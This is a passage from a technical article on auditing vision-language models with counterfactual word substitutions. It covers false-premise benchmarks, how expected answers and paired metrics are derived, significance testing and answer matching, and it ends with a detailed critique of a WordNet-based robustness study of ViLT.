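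If the picture has no wolf, the right response depends on how the question is asked. "Is there a wolf?" can be answered "no", which requires the model to judge whether an object is present. "What color is the wolf?" assumes there is one, so no color is correct, and the model has to notice, unprompted, that the question depends on an absent object. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and they call it a presupposition failure when the assumption is false. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) draws much the same distinction between the two demands.

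The zebra question put to ViLT is of the second kind. If the photograph shows a horse, the best answer to "What color is the zebra?" is that there is a horse and no zebra. A model that must pick from a fixed list may not have that answer available. A yes/no question such as "Are the wolves sitting on the bed?" is hardly better, because "no" might mean that there are no wolves or that the wolves are on the floor. Qin and colleagues therefore discarded the question types in which a replacement would cause presupposition failure.

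A model can also sensibly answer the question instead of correcting it. People often misname things, and a listener who sees a single horse may take "the zebra" as a slip and helpfully answer "brown". ViLT's "black and white" is wrong under any interpretation of the question, so an auditor can learn something from the response even without a single expected answer.

### Do models reject false premises?

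Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test this on newer models. Most do not use WordNet, but their questions resemble sibling substitutions that name something absent from the image. For *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) had one model extract a fact from an image and another write a question that assumes either the fact or a false alternative. The questions cover thirteen kinds of premise, including objects, attributes, spatial relations and common sense. Of the four existing open models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best overall. It was right 84.0% of the time when it treated a premise as false, but only 70.9% of the time when it accepted one.

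Skill at answering ordinary questions does not guarantee skill at rejecting bad ones. In *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 314 of the 1,157 questions ask about something that the image does not support, such as an absent object or a false spatial relation. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

| Model | Questions with visual evidence | Questions without it |
|---|---|---|
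| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 69.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.2 | 55.7 |

The two smaller open models did worse on ordinary questions and better on questions with false premises. A model that readily challenges premises will score well on false-premise questions even if it also challenges some true premises, so an auditor needs both scores.

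The substitutions in *FPCO-Dialog* come closest to those in a lexical framework. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) changed one word or short phrase in the description of an object, for example from "train" to "bus". Each of their 1,080 conversations begins with three questions that use the right description and continues with seven that use the wrong one. Averaged over 20 models, the responses corrected a wrong identity about 56% of the time, a wrong attribute 41% and a wrong location 15%. But the gap between identity and attribute depended on the words chosen. In a small check with alternative substitutions for 30 images, all three rates kept the same order in only 73.1% of random selections, while the low rate for location was more stable.

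Ma and colleagues do not count a response as an error just because it leaves the false premise uncorrected. When asked whether the "bus on the tracks" was at a station, GPT-5.4 answered that it appeared to be at a platform, which was true of the train. The differences between models support this caution. GPT-4o corrected about 85% of wrong identities, GPT-5 about 14% and GPT-5.4 about 42%. GPT-5 is unlikely to have been so much worse than GPT-4o at telling trains from buses, so the gap probably reflects how the models converse. The first three questions had also named the object correctly, which may have made the user's meaning clear.

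The instructions for these substitutions address the sibling problem. Ma and colleagues told the language model that wrote the replacements to choose clearly incompatible identities, such as "dog" for "cat" or "car" for "truck", and to avoid near-synonyms, broader or narrower terms, and differences of age such as "woman" and "girl". A WordNet program would need a similar filter.

Models are more likely to accept a false premise about an absent object when it resembles something in the picture. For *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired each of 258 photographs with an absent look-alike, such as a magazine where the picture shows a newspaper. They tested ten models, five of them both with and without explicit reasoning. When asked directly whether the look-alike was in the picture, the models were right 77.8% of the time on average. When a question assumed the look-alike was there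 and asked about its position, they rejected the premise 43.5% of the time. That rate was 72.8% when the question named a randomly chosen absent object instead. Siblings in WordNet often look alike, as dogs and wolves do, so they probably make harder tests than arbitrary nouns.

Across the five models in that study that could run with or without reasoning, the rejection rate for look-alikes fell from 60.9% to 40.2% when the models reasoned before answering. Wang and colleagues suggest that models can carry the false premise through their reasoning and use weak visual cues as evidence for it.

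A model that fails to reject a false premise may still be able to detect that the object is missing. In *Grounding the Ungroundable*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B 150 questions with false premises. The model rejected 68 while answering them. When told not to answer and only to name anything that the question assumed but the picture lacked, it caught 138. On VISTAQA, where this separate check was part of a larger system, it caught 222 of the 314 unsupported questions but also wrongly flagged 110 of the 843 valid ones (13%).

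An auditor could therefore ask the model two questions after a sibling substitution. "Is there a zebra?" tests whether the model can tell that the zebra is absent, and "What color is the zebra?" tests how it responds when the question assumes there is one. If the model answers only the first correctly, the false premise is a more likely cause of the error than poor recognition.

Questions that truly have no answer are hard to write. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that only 926 of 4,066 candidates passed verification for its benchmark of unanswerable questions. It also warns that models can sometimes recognise such questions from their phrasing without looking at the image. Lexical substitutions carry the same risk, since an odd word like "acrodont" or a missing plural ending could reveal that the question was altered.

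### Expected answers from scene graphs

Whitehead and colleagues did not need detailed image annotations because they used substitutions whose new answers follow from the original answers. With a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations, a program can work out the answers for other substitutions too. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) did this in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, using GQA, a VQA dataset whose images have scene graphs.

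One of their examples starts from a photograph of a zebra and the question "Is there a fence near the puddle?", whose answer is "yes". The program matches the question to a template and identifies "fence" and "puddle" as its two objects. It draws "wall" as a possible replacement for "fence" and checks that the scene graph lists no wall. The new question is "Is there a wall near the puddle?", and the program sets the expected answer to "no". If it finds no replacement for which the question's presuppositions hold, it produces no new question.

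Matching a question's words to a graph requires some of the same relations as changing those words. A question may contain "motorbike" where the graph has "motorcycle", or "animal" where the graph has "dog". A program that compares only the labels would find no animal in a picture with an annotated dog. So when Jimenez and colleagues choose an object that should be absent, they exclude the listed objects and all their hypernyms. They also exclude unlisted parts of listed objects, because a picture with an annotated car almost certainly shows a tyre.

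These filters can't detect an object that the annotators missed. If a photograph shows a wall but its graph lists none, the program will treat "no" as the right answer, and a model that correctly answers "yes" will lose a point. A "yes" based on a listed object is more reliable than a "no" based on an unlisted one, since annotators rarely list everything in a photograph.

Bitton and colleagues measured the effect by having people answer 553 original questions and their 553 altered versions. People gave the expected answer to 76.6% of the original questions and 72.3% of the altered ones. Mismatches between the picture and the graph accounted for 3.5 points of the difference of about 4. Nearly a quarter of the answers to the original questions disagreed with the key, which the researchers attribute to ambiguity in the kinds of question they selected. A model's score against such a key is hard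 to interpret without a human score on the same questions.

In TaxonomiGQA, missing annotations matter less because Qin and colleagues replace the image with a text description generated from the scene graph. An object missing from the graph is then also missing from the model's input, but the model no longer sees a picture. For tests with real images, human checks remain useful. Jimenez and colleagues had five people answer each question in a sample from every test and let them mark questions as ambiguous, which would also expose vague deletions and doubtful antonyms.

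### Rules by type of change

The table gives the answer an auditor can expect for each combination of change and question form. "Open" means the original answer does not determine the new one, so someone has to check the picture or a reliable annotation. Every row assumes the new word has the right sense and fits the grammar of the question.

| Change | Question form | Expected answer | Conditions |
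|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Any | Same as before | The words are interchangeable in this context |
| Broader term | "Is there a dog?" | "Yes" stays "yes"; after "no", open | No adjective such as "large" before the noun |
| Narrower term | "Is there an animal?" | "No" stays "no"; after "yes", open | No adjective such as "large" before the noun |
| Broader term | "Are all the dogs asleep?" | "No" stays "no"; after "yes", open | The picture contains dogs |
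| Narrower term | "Are all the animals asleep?" | "Yes" stays "yes"; after "no", open | The picture contains the narrower kind |
| Broader term | "Are there no dogs?" | "No" stays "no"; after "yes", open | "No" clearly means that there are some |
| Narrower term | "Are there no animals?" | "Yes" stays "yes"; after "no", open | "Yes" clearly means that there are none |
| Broader term | "How many dogs are there?" | The same number or more | Exact number requires a count |
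| Narrower term | "How many animals are there?" | The same number or fewer | Zero stays zero |
| Broader term | "Is the dog brown?" | Same as before | Only one object fits the broader term |
| Narrower term | "Is the animal brown?" | Same as before | The object belongs to the narrower kind; otherwise the presupposition fails |
| Contradictory antonym | "Is the window open?" | Opposite answer | One window, with no third state |
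| Contrary antonym | "Is the man tall?" | "Yes" becomes "no"; after "no", open | The question is about one man |
| Sibling | "Is this animal a dog?" | "Yes" becomes "no"; after "no", open | The two categories exclude each other |
| Sibling | "Is there a dog?" | Open | Check whether the new object is present |
| Sibling | "What color is the horse?" | A correction, or an answer that is true of the horse | The new object is absent and the response format allows a correction |
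| Adjective deleted | "Is there a brown dog?" | "Yes" stays "yes"; after "no", open | The adjective only narrows the noun |
| Adjective deleted | "What's near the open window?" | Same as before | Only one object fits the shorter description |
| Noun deleted | "Do you see the white small dog?" | None | The remaining words do not form a complete question |

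## How is the model's response scored?

With the expected answers in hand, an auditor can mark each response right or wrong, and every pair of questions then falls into one of four groups. Suppose an auditor takes 100 questions, replaces one word in each with a synonym, and gets these results:

| | Right on the counterfactual question | Wrong on the counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original question | 60 | 20 |
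| Wrong on the original question | 10 | 10 |

The questions are open, such as "What is on the sofa?", and each has a single right answer. Of the 10 pairs with two wrong answers, the model repeated the same wrong answer in 5 and gave two different ones in the other 5.

### Measures for a single change

Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly (60), *b* the number in which it answers only the original question correctly (20), *c* the number in which it answers only the counterfactual question correctly (10), and *N* the total number of pairs (100).

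| Measure | Formula | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | (a + b) / N | 80% | How often is the model right on the original questions? |
| Accuracy after the change | (a + c) / N | 70% | How often is it right on the counterfactual questions? |
| Absolute drop | (b − c) / N | 10 points | How much accuracy does the change cost on balance? |
| Relative drop | (b − c) / (a + b) | 12.5% | What share of its original accuracy does the model lose? |
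| Rate of changed answers | Pairs with two different answers / N | 35% | How often does the answer change with the wording? |
| Self-consistency | Pairs whose answers relate as they should / N | 65% | Do the two answers fit together, right or wrong? |
| Comprehensive accuracy | a / N | 60% | How often is the model right on both questions? |
| Conditional accuracy | a / (a + b) | 75% | If the model is right at first, how often does it stay right? |

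The drop in accuracy is much smaller than the rate of changed answers because the model gained 10 right answers while losing 20. If it had gained 20, accuracy would not have dropped at all, even though the new word would have changed at least 40 answers. A model can also have high accuracy and still change its answers often. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical vision-language model that was right on 78.7% of questions about chest X-rays but changed its answer on 74% when the wording changed. If both figures cover the same questions, the model was right at first and then changed its answer on at least 52.7% of them.

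Self-consistency comes from Jimenez and colleagues, who count a pair as consistent if the two answers are the same in an invariance test, or different in a directional test. It doesn't use the reference answers, so a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 100% on any invariance test and 0% on any directional test. Self-consistency also depends on the answer format. If the 100 questions in the example had been yes/no questions, self-consistency would have been 70% instead of 65%, because all 10 pairs with two wrong answers would have been consistent, with only one wrong answer to repeat.

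A model can also be consistent because it makes little use of the picture. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) rephrased questions about chest X-rays and also replaced the X-rays with a blank grey image. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger of two Google models, MedGemma-27B, changed its answer after rephrasing less often than MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But it also gave the same answer without the X-ray more often (85.0% against 66.4%). A blank-image run is easy to add to any test that reports self-consistency.

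Conditional accuracy separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the original question. If a model cannot find the dog in a picture, failing to find the "canine" is little evidence of whether it knows the word. But each model is scored on a different set of questions. A weak model that gets only 20 originals right, all easy, could still get 18 right after the change and score 90%. The auditor should therefore report accuracy on the original questions alongside conditional accuracy.

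### Why the old answer is the wrong key for a directional test

In an invariance test the old answer is still right, so the auditor can use one answer key for both questions. If the 100 pairs are instead yes/no questions with contradictory antonyms, such as "Is the window open?" and "Is the window closed?", the correct answer flips. With the same four counts as before, the model is right on 70 of the counterfactual questions, but an auditor who kept the old key would mark those 70 answers wrong and the other 30 right. The auditor would record an accuracy of 30% and a drop of 50 points, when the real drop is 10. Under the old key, a perfect model would appear to fall from 100% to 0%, and a model that ignored the changed word would show no drop.

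A drop in accuracy against the original answer is meaningful only in an invariance test, where the correct answer should stay the same. When the original answer does not determine the new one, as with most sibling substitutions, an auditor who has not checked the picture can report how often the model's answer changed but cannot call the changes errors.

### Measures for several variants of one question

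An auditor can also make several counterfactual questions from one original. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, score a group of *n* wordings with a consensus score, CS(*k*). It is the share of all subsets of *k* wordings in which the model answers every one correctly, averaged over the groups. If the model is right on *m* of the *n* wordings, the score for that group is

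CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A model that is right on three of four wordings scores 75% for *k* = 1, 50% for *k* = 2, 25% for *k* = 3 and 0% for *k* = 4.

For pairs, CS(2) should equal comprehensive accuracy, which is 60% in the example. In practice it can be higher, because Shah and colleagues define "correct" leniently. VQAv2 has ten human answers per question. Standard VQA accuracy gives partial credit to an answer that only one or two people gave, but the consensus score counts it as fully correct. This explains an odd result that Whitehead and colleagues report for VQA P2. One model, XNM, had an accuracy of 68.3% on the original questions and 64.7% on the altered ones, but a consensus score of 68.8%. No model can be right on both questions of a pair more often than it is right on either one, so accuracy and the consensus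 score must use different standards, and subtracting one from the other would make no sense.

For chains of broader terms, Qin and colleagues use hierarchical consistency, a measure from earlier research. Let r be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let original question *i* have *kᵢ* broader versions. Then

HC = (1/N) · Σᵢ r(i, original) · r(i, 1) · … · r(i, kᵢ)

One wrong answer makes the whole product zero. Suppose a model is right about "dog", "canine" and "animal" but wrong about "carnivore". Its accuracy over the four questions is 75%. Its conditional accuracy is 67%, because it was right about "dog" and then about two of the three broader terms. Its hierarchical consistency for that chain is 0. Qin and colleagues use a stricter r, which is 1 only if the model correctly answers both the question and four others in which a term from outside the chain replaces the noun.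 Random yes-or-no guesses would all be correct one time in 32.

All-or-nothing measures depend on the number of variants, and so does the share of questions whose answer changes at least once. If each variant had an independent probability *p* of changing the answer, the probability of at least one change among *m* variants would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 slightly altered versions of each image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 7% of the alterations changed the answer, but 36% of the images had at least one change. Independent changes would have produced about 86%, so the changes must have clustered on a minority of questions. The 36% figure is hard to interpret without knowing that each image had 27 variants.

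It is not always clear which of the two rates a study reports. Sadanandan and Behzadan define their flip rate as the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, but they label their main results as rates per paraphrase. Their three collections average 2.7, 2.8 and 4.0 paraphrases per question, so under the first definition the last collection would tend to have a higher flip rate even if the model were equally stable on all three.

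Rosenfeld and colleagues also compute the entropy of the answers, which reflects how widely they are spread:

H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of wordings that received answer *a*. If all ten wordings of a question get the same answer, H is 0. With natural logarithms, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 and a five-to-five split gives 0.69. Entropy does not depend on which answer is right or which wording came first. If the model answers "brown" to the original question and "black" to all nine variants, H is 0.33. H is also 0.33 if it answers "brown" to the original and eight variants and "black" to the ninth. The rate of changed answers is 100% in the first case and 11% in the second. Entropy helps find unstable questions in an invariance test, but it doesn't help when the variants have different expected answers.

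### Can a 10-point drop be chance?

The 70 pairs on which the model was right twice or wrong twice do not affect the size of the drop, which depends only on the 30 discordant pairs, those with one right and one wrong answer. If the new words made the model neither better nor worse on balance, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other. McNemar's test therefore treats them as 30 tosses of a fair coin and asks how often the split would be at least as uneven as 20 to 10:

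p = 2 · Σᵢ C(30, i) / 2³⁰, for i from 0 to 10

The result is about 0.10, meaning that a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version too cautious and prefer a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Mid-p gives about 0.07 here, still above the threshold.

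The same 10-point drop would be strong evidence if the model had lost 10 right answers and gained none, since p would then be 0.002. More pairs would also strengthen the evidence. With 200 pairs in the same proportions as the example, the discordant pairs would split 40 to 20 and p would be about 0.01.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. The standard error of the drop is 5.4 points, using the formula for paired differences in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Evan Miller, 2024), so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 20.6 points. The data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a loss of a quarter of the original accuracy. This interval may be too narrow, since *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that such formulas usually understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

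These calculations also assume that the pairs are independent. If the 100 pairs came from 25 original questions with four variants each, one hard photograph could produce four errors, and the uncertainty would probably be larger than calculated. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Evan Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping made the standard error three times as large. One remedy is to draw repeated random samples of whole original questions, each with all its variants, and measure how much the drop varies from sample to sample. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, does this for any grouped items.

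An auditor who tests many word relations separately will find some statistically significant drops by chance. If eight independent types of change have no effect, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 34%. Holm's procedure, which *evalci* also offers, corrects for this by requiring the smallest of the eight p-values to be below 0.05/8, or about 0.006, the next smallest to be below 0.05/7, and so on.

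McNemar's test also cannot show whether the wording affects the model's answers at all, because p = 1 whenever as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, however many change. To find out whether the new words caused the changes, the auditor needs to know how often the model changes its answer when the same question is repeated.

### Repeating the unchanged question

Many models choose each word of an answer partly at random. If a model answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, two runs of the same question will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. An auditor who asked each version once would wrongly attribute these disagreements to the new word. This randomness raises the rate of changed answers and lowers self-consistency. It does not bias the measured drop in accuracy, but it does make it less precise.

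The remedy is to ask the original question twice and use how often the two answers differ as a baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls comparing an unchanged model with itself a null test. It cites earlier measurements in which results from the same version of a model differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If the baseline in the example were 7%, the new words would account for roughly 28 of the 35 percentage points of changed answers.

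Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero makes the model choose the most probable word each time. This removes most of the noise, but not all. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on which other requests the hardware is processing at the same time (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). When two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing only the hardware and batch size gave one reasoning model's accuracy a standard deviation of up to 9% on a mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems and requires long answers, in which one different word can change everything after it. There is less room for this effect in a one-word answer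 about a photograph.

Evan Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. At temperature zero, a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49% changes its answer, while a model whose probability falls from 95% to 55% does not, although the new word affected the second model far more. If the provider discloses the probabilities, the auditor can compare them directly, and otherwise can ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's example, two runs per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four runs reduce it by half.

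Averaging over repeated runs may matter more than it seems. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of language models on the same questions and found that run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 8 points to between 2 and 4. The paper compares models, not wordings, but two versions of a question put to one model should have at least as much in common. Once the run-to-run noise is small, only more questions will narrow the interval further.

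### Matching free-text answers

All these measures require a program or a person to decide whether two answers are the same. If the model answers "brown" to one question and "It's a brown horse." to the other, a program that compares the strings will record a change. Rosenfeld and colleagues remove capitals, final full stops and stray spaces, and use questions that call for a choice or a very short answer. These steps don't match "sofa" with "couch", which a lexical resource could do, or "brown" with "chestnut", which may need a human decision.

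For yes/no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan search the response for words such as "present" or "absent". They excluded 3.2% to 8.7% of responses, depending on the model, because they could not classify them. Many were refusals or hedges such as "possibly". The 8.7% figure is close to the whole drop in the 100-pair example, so exclusions on this scale could hide or create an effect, especially if an unusual word makes a model hedge more often. An auditor should report exclusions separately for the original and the counterfactual questions.

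Strict matching can greatly exaggerate a model's sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 science questions with 12 different sets of instructions. When they counted the model's most probable option as its answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The instructions varied the answer format as well as the wording, so strict matching probably exaggerates sensitivity less when only a single word is substituted.

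Better matching removed most of the apparent swings in accuracy, but some individual answers still changed. Human raters checked 50 of those science questions and found that for 14% of them, the correctness of Gemma-2's answer varied across the 12 sets of instructions.

A judge model makes errors, but Kaplan argues that they cancel out in a before-and-after comparison if the judge makes the same errors both times. With counterfactual questions, the errors may differ when the new word is rare or creates a false premise. If a model answers "No, those are dogs" to "Are the wolves sitting on the bed?", a weak judge or a keyword search may record only the "no" and miss the correction. Hua and colleagues found close agreement between their judge and human raters, but an auditor should repeat that check on the counterfactual questions, including pairs that the judge marked as unchanged.

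## What did a WordNet-based test of the model ViLT find?

ViLT's accuracy fell after every kind of change that Stoikou and colleagues made to the questions. On VQAv2 it lost between 12.7 and 26.0 percentage points, depending on which word they changed and how. They interpret these losses as signs of bias and poor robustness. But they scored the new answers against the old answer key, so part of the drop comes from marking sensible answers wrong.

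### The model and the questions

ViLT is small by current standards, with 87.4 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Kim, Son and Kim (2021) designed it to be faster than earlier vision-language models, most of which first ran a separate program over the picture to detect objects. ViLT instead cuts the picture into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and feeds them into a single network together with the words of the question. It took about 15 milliseconds per input, while models with an object detector took 650 to 925. It scored 71.26% on a VQAv2 test set, compared with 75.95% for the best of the slower models.

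Stoikou and colleagues describe ViLT as composing its answers freely, but Kim and colleagues trained it to pick one of 3,129 answers. The list evidently includes "nothing", which ViLT gave in reply to some altered questions, but it is unlikely to include a correction such as "that is a horse".

Stoikou and colleagues took their questions from VQAv2 and from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects, attributes and relations, plus questions and answers. For each type of change, they selected questions that contained a suitable word, measured ViLT's accuracy on them, changed the word, and measured accuracy again with the same pictures. They counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer, by a rule they do not specify.

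ViLT had probably seen the VQAv2 questions before. Kim and colleagues trained it on the training and validation questions, except those for 1,000 validation images. Stoikou and colleagues do not say which part of VQAv2 they used, but they needed reference answers, which the organisers withhold for the test questions, so they probably used training or validation questions. ViLT's accuracy on the original questions was 75% to 77% for most types of change, higher than its official score. Looser matching of answers could explain the difference, but so could earlier training on the same questions. If ViLT had trained on them, some of its drop in accuracy on the reworded questions may come from memorised answers that no longer helped.

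### The drops in accuracy

The table shows accuracy before and after each change, and the relative drop, all as percentages. "Common" colours occur in the datasets, while "uncommon" ones, such as azure, come from the rest of the Matplotlib list.

| Change | VQAv2 before | VQAv2 after | Relative drop | Visual Genome before | Visual Genome after | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to synonym | 76.8 | 64.1 | 16.5 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 15.1 |
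| Adjective to synonym | 75.1 | 56.9 (probably 59.6) | 24.2 (printed as 20.6) | 47.0 | 37.4 | 20.4 |
| Noun to hypernym | 75.2 | 60.8 | 19.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 | 24.0 |
| Noun to hyponym | 75.1 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 53.5 | 36.1 | 32.5 |
| Noun to sibling | 76.9 | 54.0 | 29.8 | 54.0 | 33.4 | 38.1 |
| Noun deleted | 76.9 | 59.1 | 23.1 | 53.9 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Near colour, common | 70.0 | 48.3 | 31.0 | 47.5 | 30.9 | 34.9 |
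| Near colour, uncommon | 70.0 | 48.3 | 31.0 | 47.5 | 30.9 | 34.9 |
| Distant colour, common | 69.6 | 45.8 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 29.0 | 38.2 |
| Distant colour, uncommon | 69.6 | 43.6 | 37.4 | 46.9 | 22.4 | 52.2 |

Stoikou and colleagues report inconsistent VQAv2 figures for adjective synonyms. They give a relative drop of 20.6%, but a fall from 75.1% to 56.9% is a relative drop of 24.2%. An accuracy of 59.6% would give 20.6%, so two digits in 56.9% were probably swapped. The other eleven relative drops in the same table are correct, which makes a typing error more likely than a different formula.

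The results for near colours also look odd. On each dataset, common and uncommon replacements produced the same accuracy to one decimal place. That could be a coincidence, but one set of results may have ended up in both columns.

Even before the questions were changed, ViLT scored lower on Visual Genome than on VQAv2, which Stoikou and colleagues expected because its training had optimised it for VQAv2. Every type of change lowered its score by fewer percentage points on Visual Genome than on VQAv2. As a proportion of the original score, however, the drop was larger on Visual Genome for every type except synonyms.

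Stoikou and colleagues do not report how many questions each row covers, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the drops in accuracy. They also do not report how often ViLT answered both questions in a pair correctly. For verb synonyms on VQAv2, that share could be anywhere from 40.9% to 64.1%, given the two reported accuracies.

### How a perfect model would score

The main limit of the test is that Stoikou and colleagues had no new reference answers for the altered questions, so they counted a response as right only if it matched the original answer. ViLT said that six glasses in one picture held red wine. When the question asked about gold or "darkturquoise" wine instead, it answered "0". Both zeros are reasonable, and Stoikou and colleagues praise them, but they count as errors because the original answer was six. The same happened when ViLT said that the kites were in the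 air but not in the water, and that a woman was wearing a helmet on her head but nothing on her throat.

If the right answer changed for 30 out of every 100 sibling questions, a perfect model scored against the original answer key would fall from 100% to 70%, a relative drop of 30%. ViLT's drop on VQAv2 was 29.8%. Nobody has counted how many answers should have changed, so the sibling result is about equally consistent with a model that handled the new nouns correctly and one that did not.

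The same problem affects the rows for hyponyms, colours and deletions. It affects hypernyms less, because many "yes" answers remain correct for the broader term. Among the noun substitutions, the drop on both datasets is smallest for hypernyms and largest for siblings. A competent model would produce the same order, so the ranking is not evidence of bias.

Replacing a word with a synonym leaves the original answer correct, so the synonym rows are the best measure of error in the table. Even in these rows, some of the new words had the wrong sense or form. The 12.7-point loss for verbs on VQAv2 includes flawed questions such as whether ViLT could "understand" motorcycle helmets.

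Stoikou and colleagues expected near colours to have little or no effect, but these lowered ViLT's performance almost as much as distant colours did. For common colours on VQAv2, the relative drop was 31.0% with near colours and 34.2% with distant ones. One explanation is that ViLT reacts to any unexpected colour word. But the near colours were not always close. In one published example the common replacement for "purple" is "blue", which most people would call a different colour, and in another "green" becomes "forestgreen", written as one word.

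The method in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) trains models on altered questions and assigns each question a new answer instead of reusing the old one.

### From single answers to general rules

Stoikou and colleagues consider accuracy too coarse to explain ViLT's behaviour, so they also examine individual pairs of answers. Each pair gives what they call a local explanation, of the form "if this word changes in this question, the answer changes". When many pairs seem to follow the same pattern, they combine them into a global rule. For example, they inferred from cases like the question about motorcycle helmets that ViLT is biased towards "see" and wrongly changes its answer when a synonym replaces that word.

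For these rules they compare the new answer with ViLT's own earlier answer, whether or not that was correct. This avoids the faulty answer key, but someone must then judge whether each changed answer should have changed. They made those judgements by inspection and published no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many questions the rule about "see" rests on or how often ViLT broke it. It would have helped to report the number of questions each rule covers, the share that follow it, and the rate of changed answers for comparable words.

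Without a fixed standard, the same behaviour can be judged in opposite ways. ViLT tended to keep its answer when any other colour replaced "gray", which Stoikou and colleagues call a bias when the new colour is distant and robustness when it is near. When another colour replaced "green", ViLT tended to change its answer, which they call logical for distant colours and confused for near ones. A simpler description of all four findings is that ViLT's answers depended on the word "green" and hardly at all on the word "gray". "Silver" fits neither pattern, since ViLT kept its answer for distant colours but changed it for uncommon near ones.

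Stoikou and colleagues also report that ViLT is stable when a synonym does not suit the context, but their example contradicts this. ViLT answered "very" to "How delicious does this look?" and "not very" to "How delightful does this look?"

### Which examples show a fault?

In some of the published examples, the model probably made an error. In others, the new word had the wrong sense or the new question had no right answer.

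| Change | ViLT's answers | Conclusion of Stoikou and colleagues | More cautious reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the horse/zebra? | brown / black and white | ViLT answers from pre-training but is "not fooled" | Fault: the second answer is false of the animal in the picture |
| Are all the players wearing black shirts/camise? | no / yes | ViLT adapts well to a narrower term | Probable fault: the answers contradict each other |
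| Does the man look happy/felicitous? | no / yes | ViLT is weak on rare synonyms | Unclear: the word is rare and does not fit |
| Do you see/understand any motorcycle helmets? | no / yes | ViLT is biased towards "see" | Wrong sense |
| Are there multiple vegetables on the plate/base? | yes / no | ViLT fails with very broad terms | Wrong sense |
| What is surrounding the silver/navy fire hydrant? | posts / posts | ViLT ignores neutral colours | No right answer if no hydrant is navy |
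| Is the bathroom/workroom organized? | yes / yes | ViLT cannot tell rooms apart | No right answer if the room is only a bathroom |
| What bird is on the man's bike/truck? | parrot / parrot | ViLT ignores the changed noun | No right answer, but "parrot" is true of the bird |
| Are those kites in the air/water? | yes / no | ViLT reasons correctly | Correct, though the old key counts it as an error |
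| Is this a small/little town? | yes / yes | ViLT handles words for size well | Consistent, but ignoring the adjective would look the same |

The zebra answer is the clearest fault, but Stoikou and colleagues are surprisingly lenient about it, pointing out that "brown" would have been a false statement about zebras. A later experiment suggests that words for absent things can also mislead other models. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model, answered 88.6% of questions correctly when they named nothing absent from the picture, and 71.5% when they named something absent. The comparison is imperfect because the first group of questions asked for short answers and the second for "yes" or "no".

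The shirts example shows how the lack of a rule for expected answers can lead to the wrong judgment of a model's answer. A camise is a kind of shirt, so if not all the players are wearing black shirts, they cannot all be wearing black camises, and the answer should have stayed "no". But Stoikou and colleagues cite the change to "yes" as a sign of skill. They cite the same change as an error when "garment" replaces "shirts", although the answer can be "no" for shirts and "yes" for garments.

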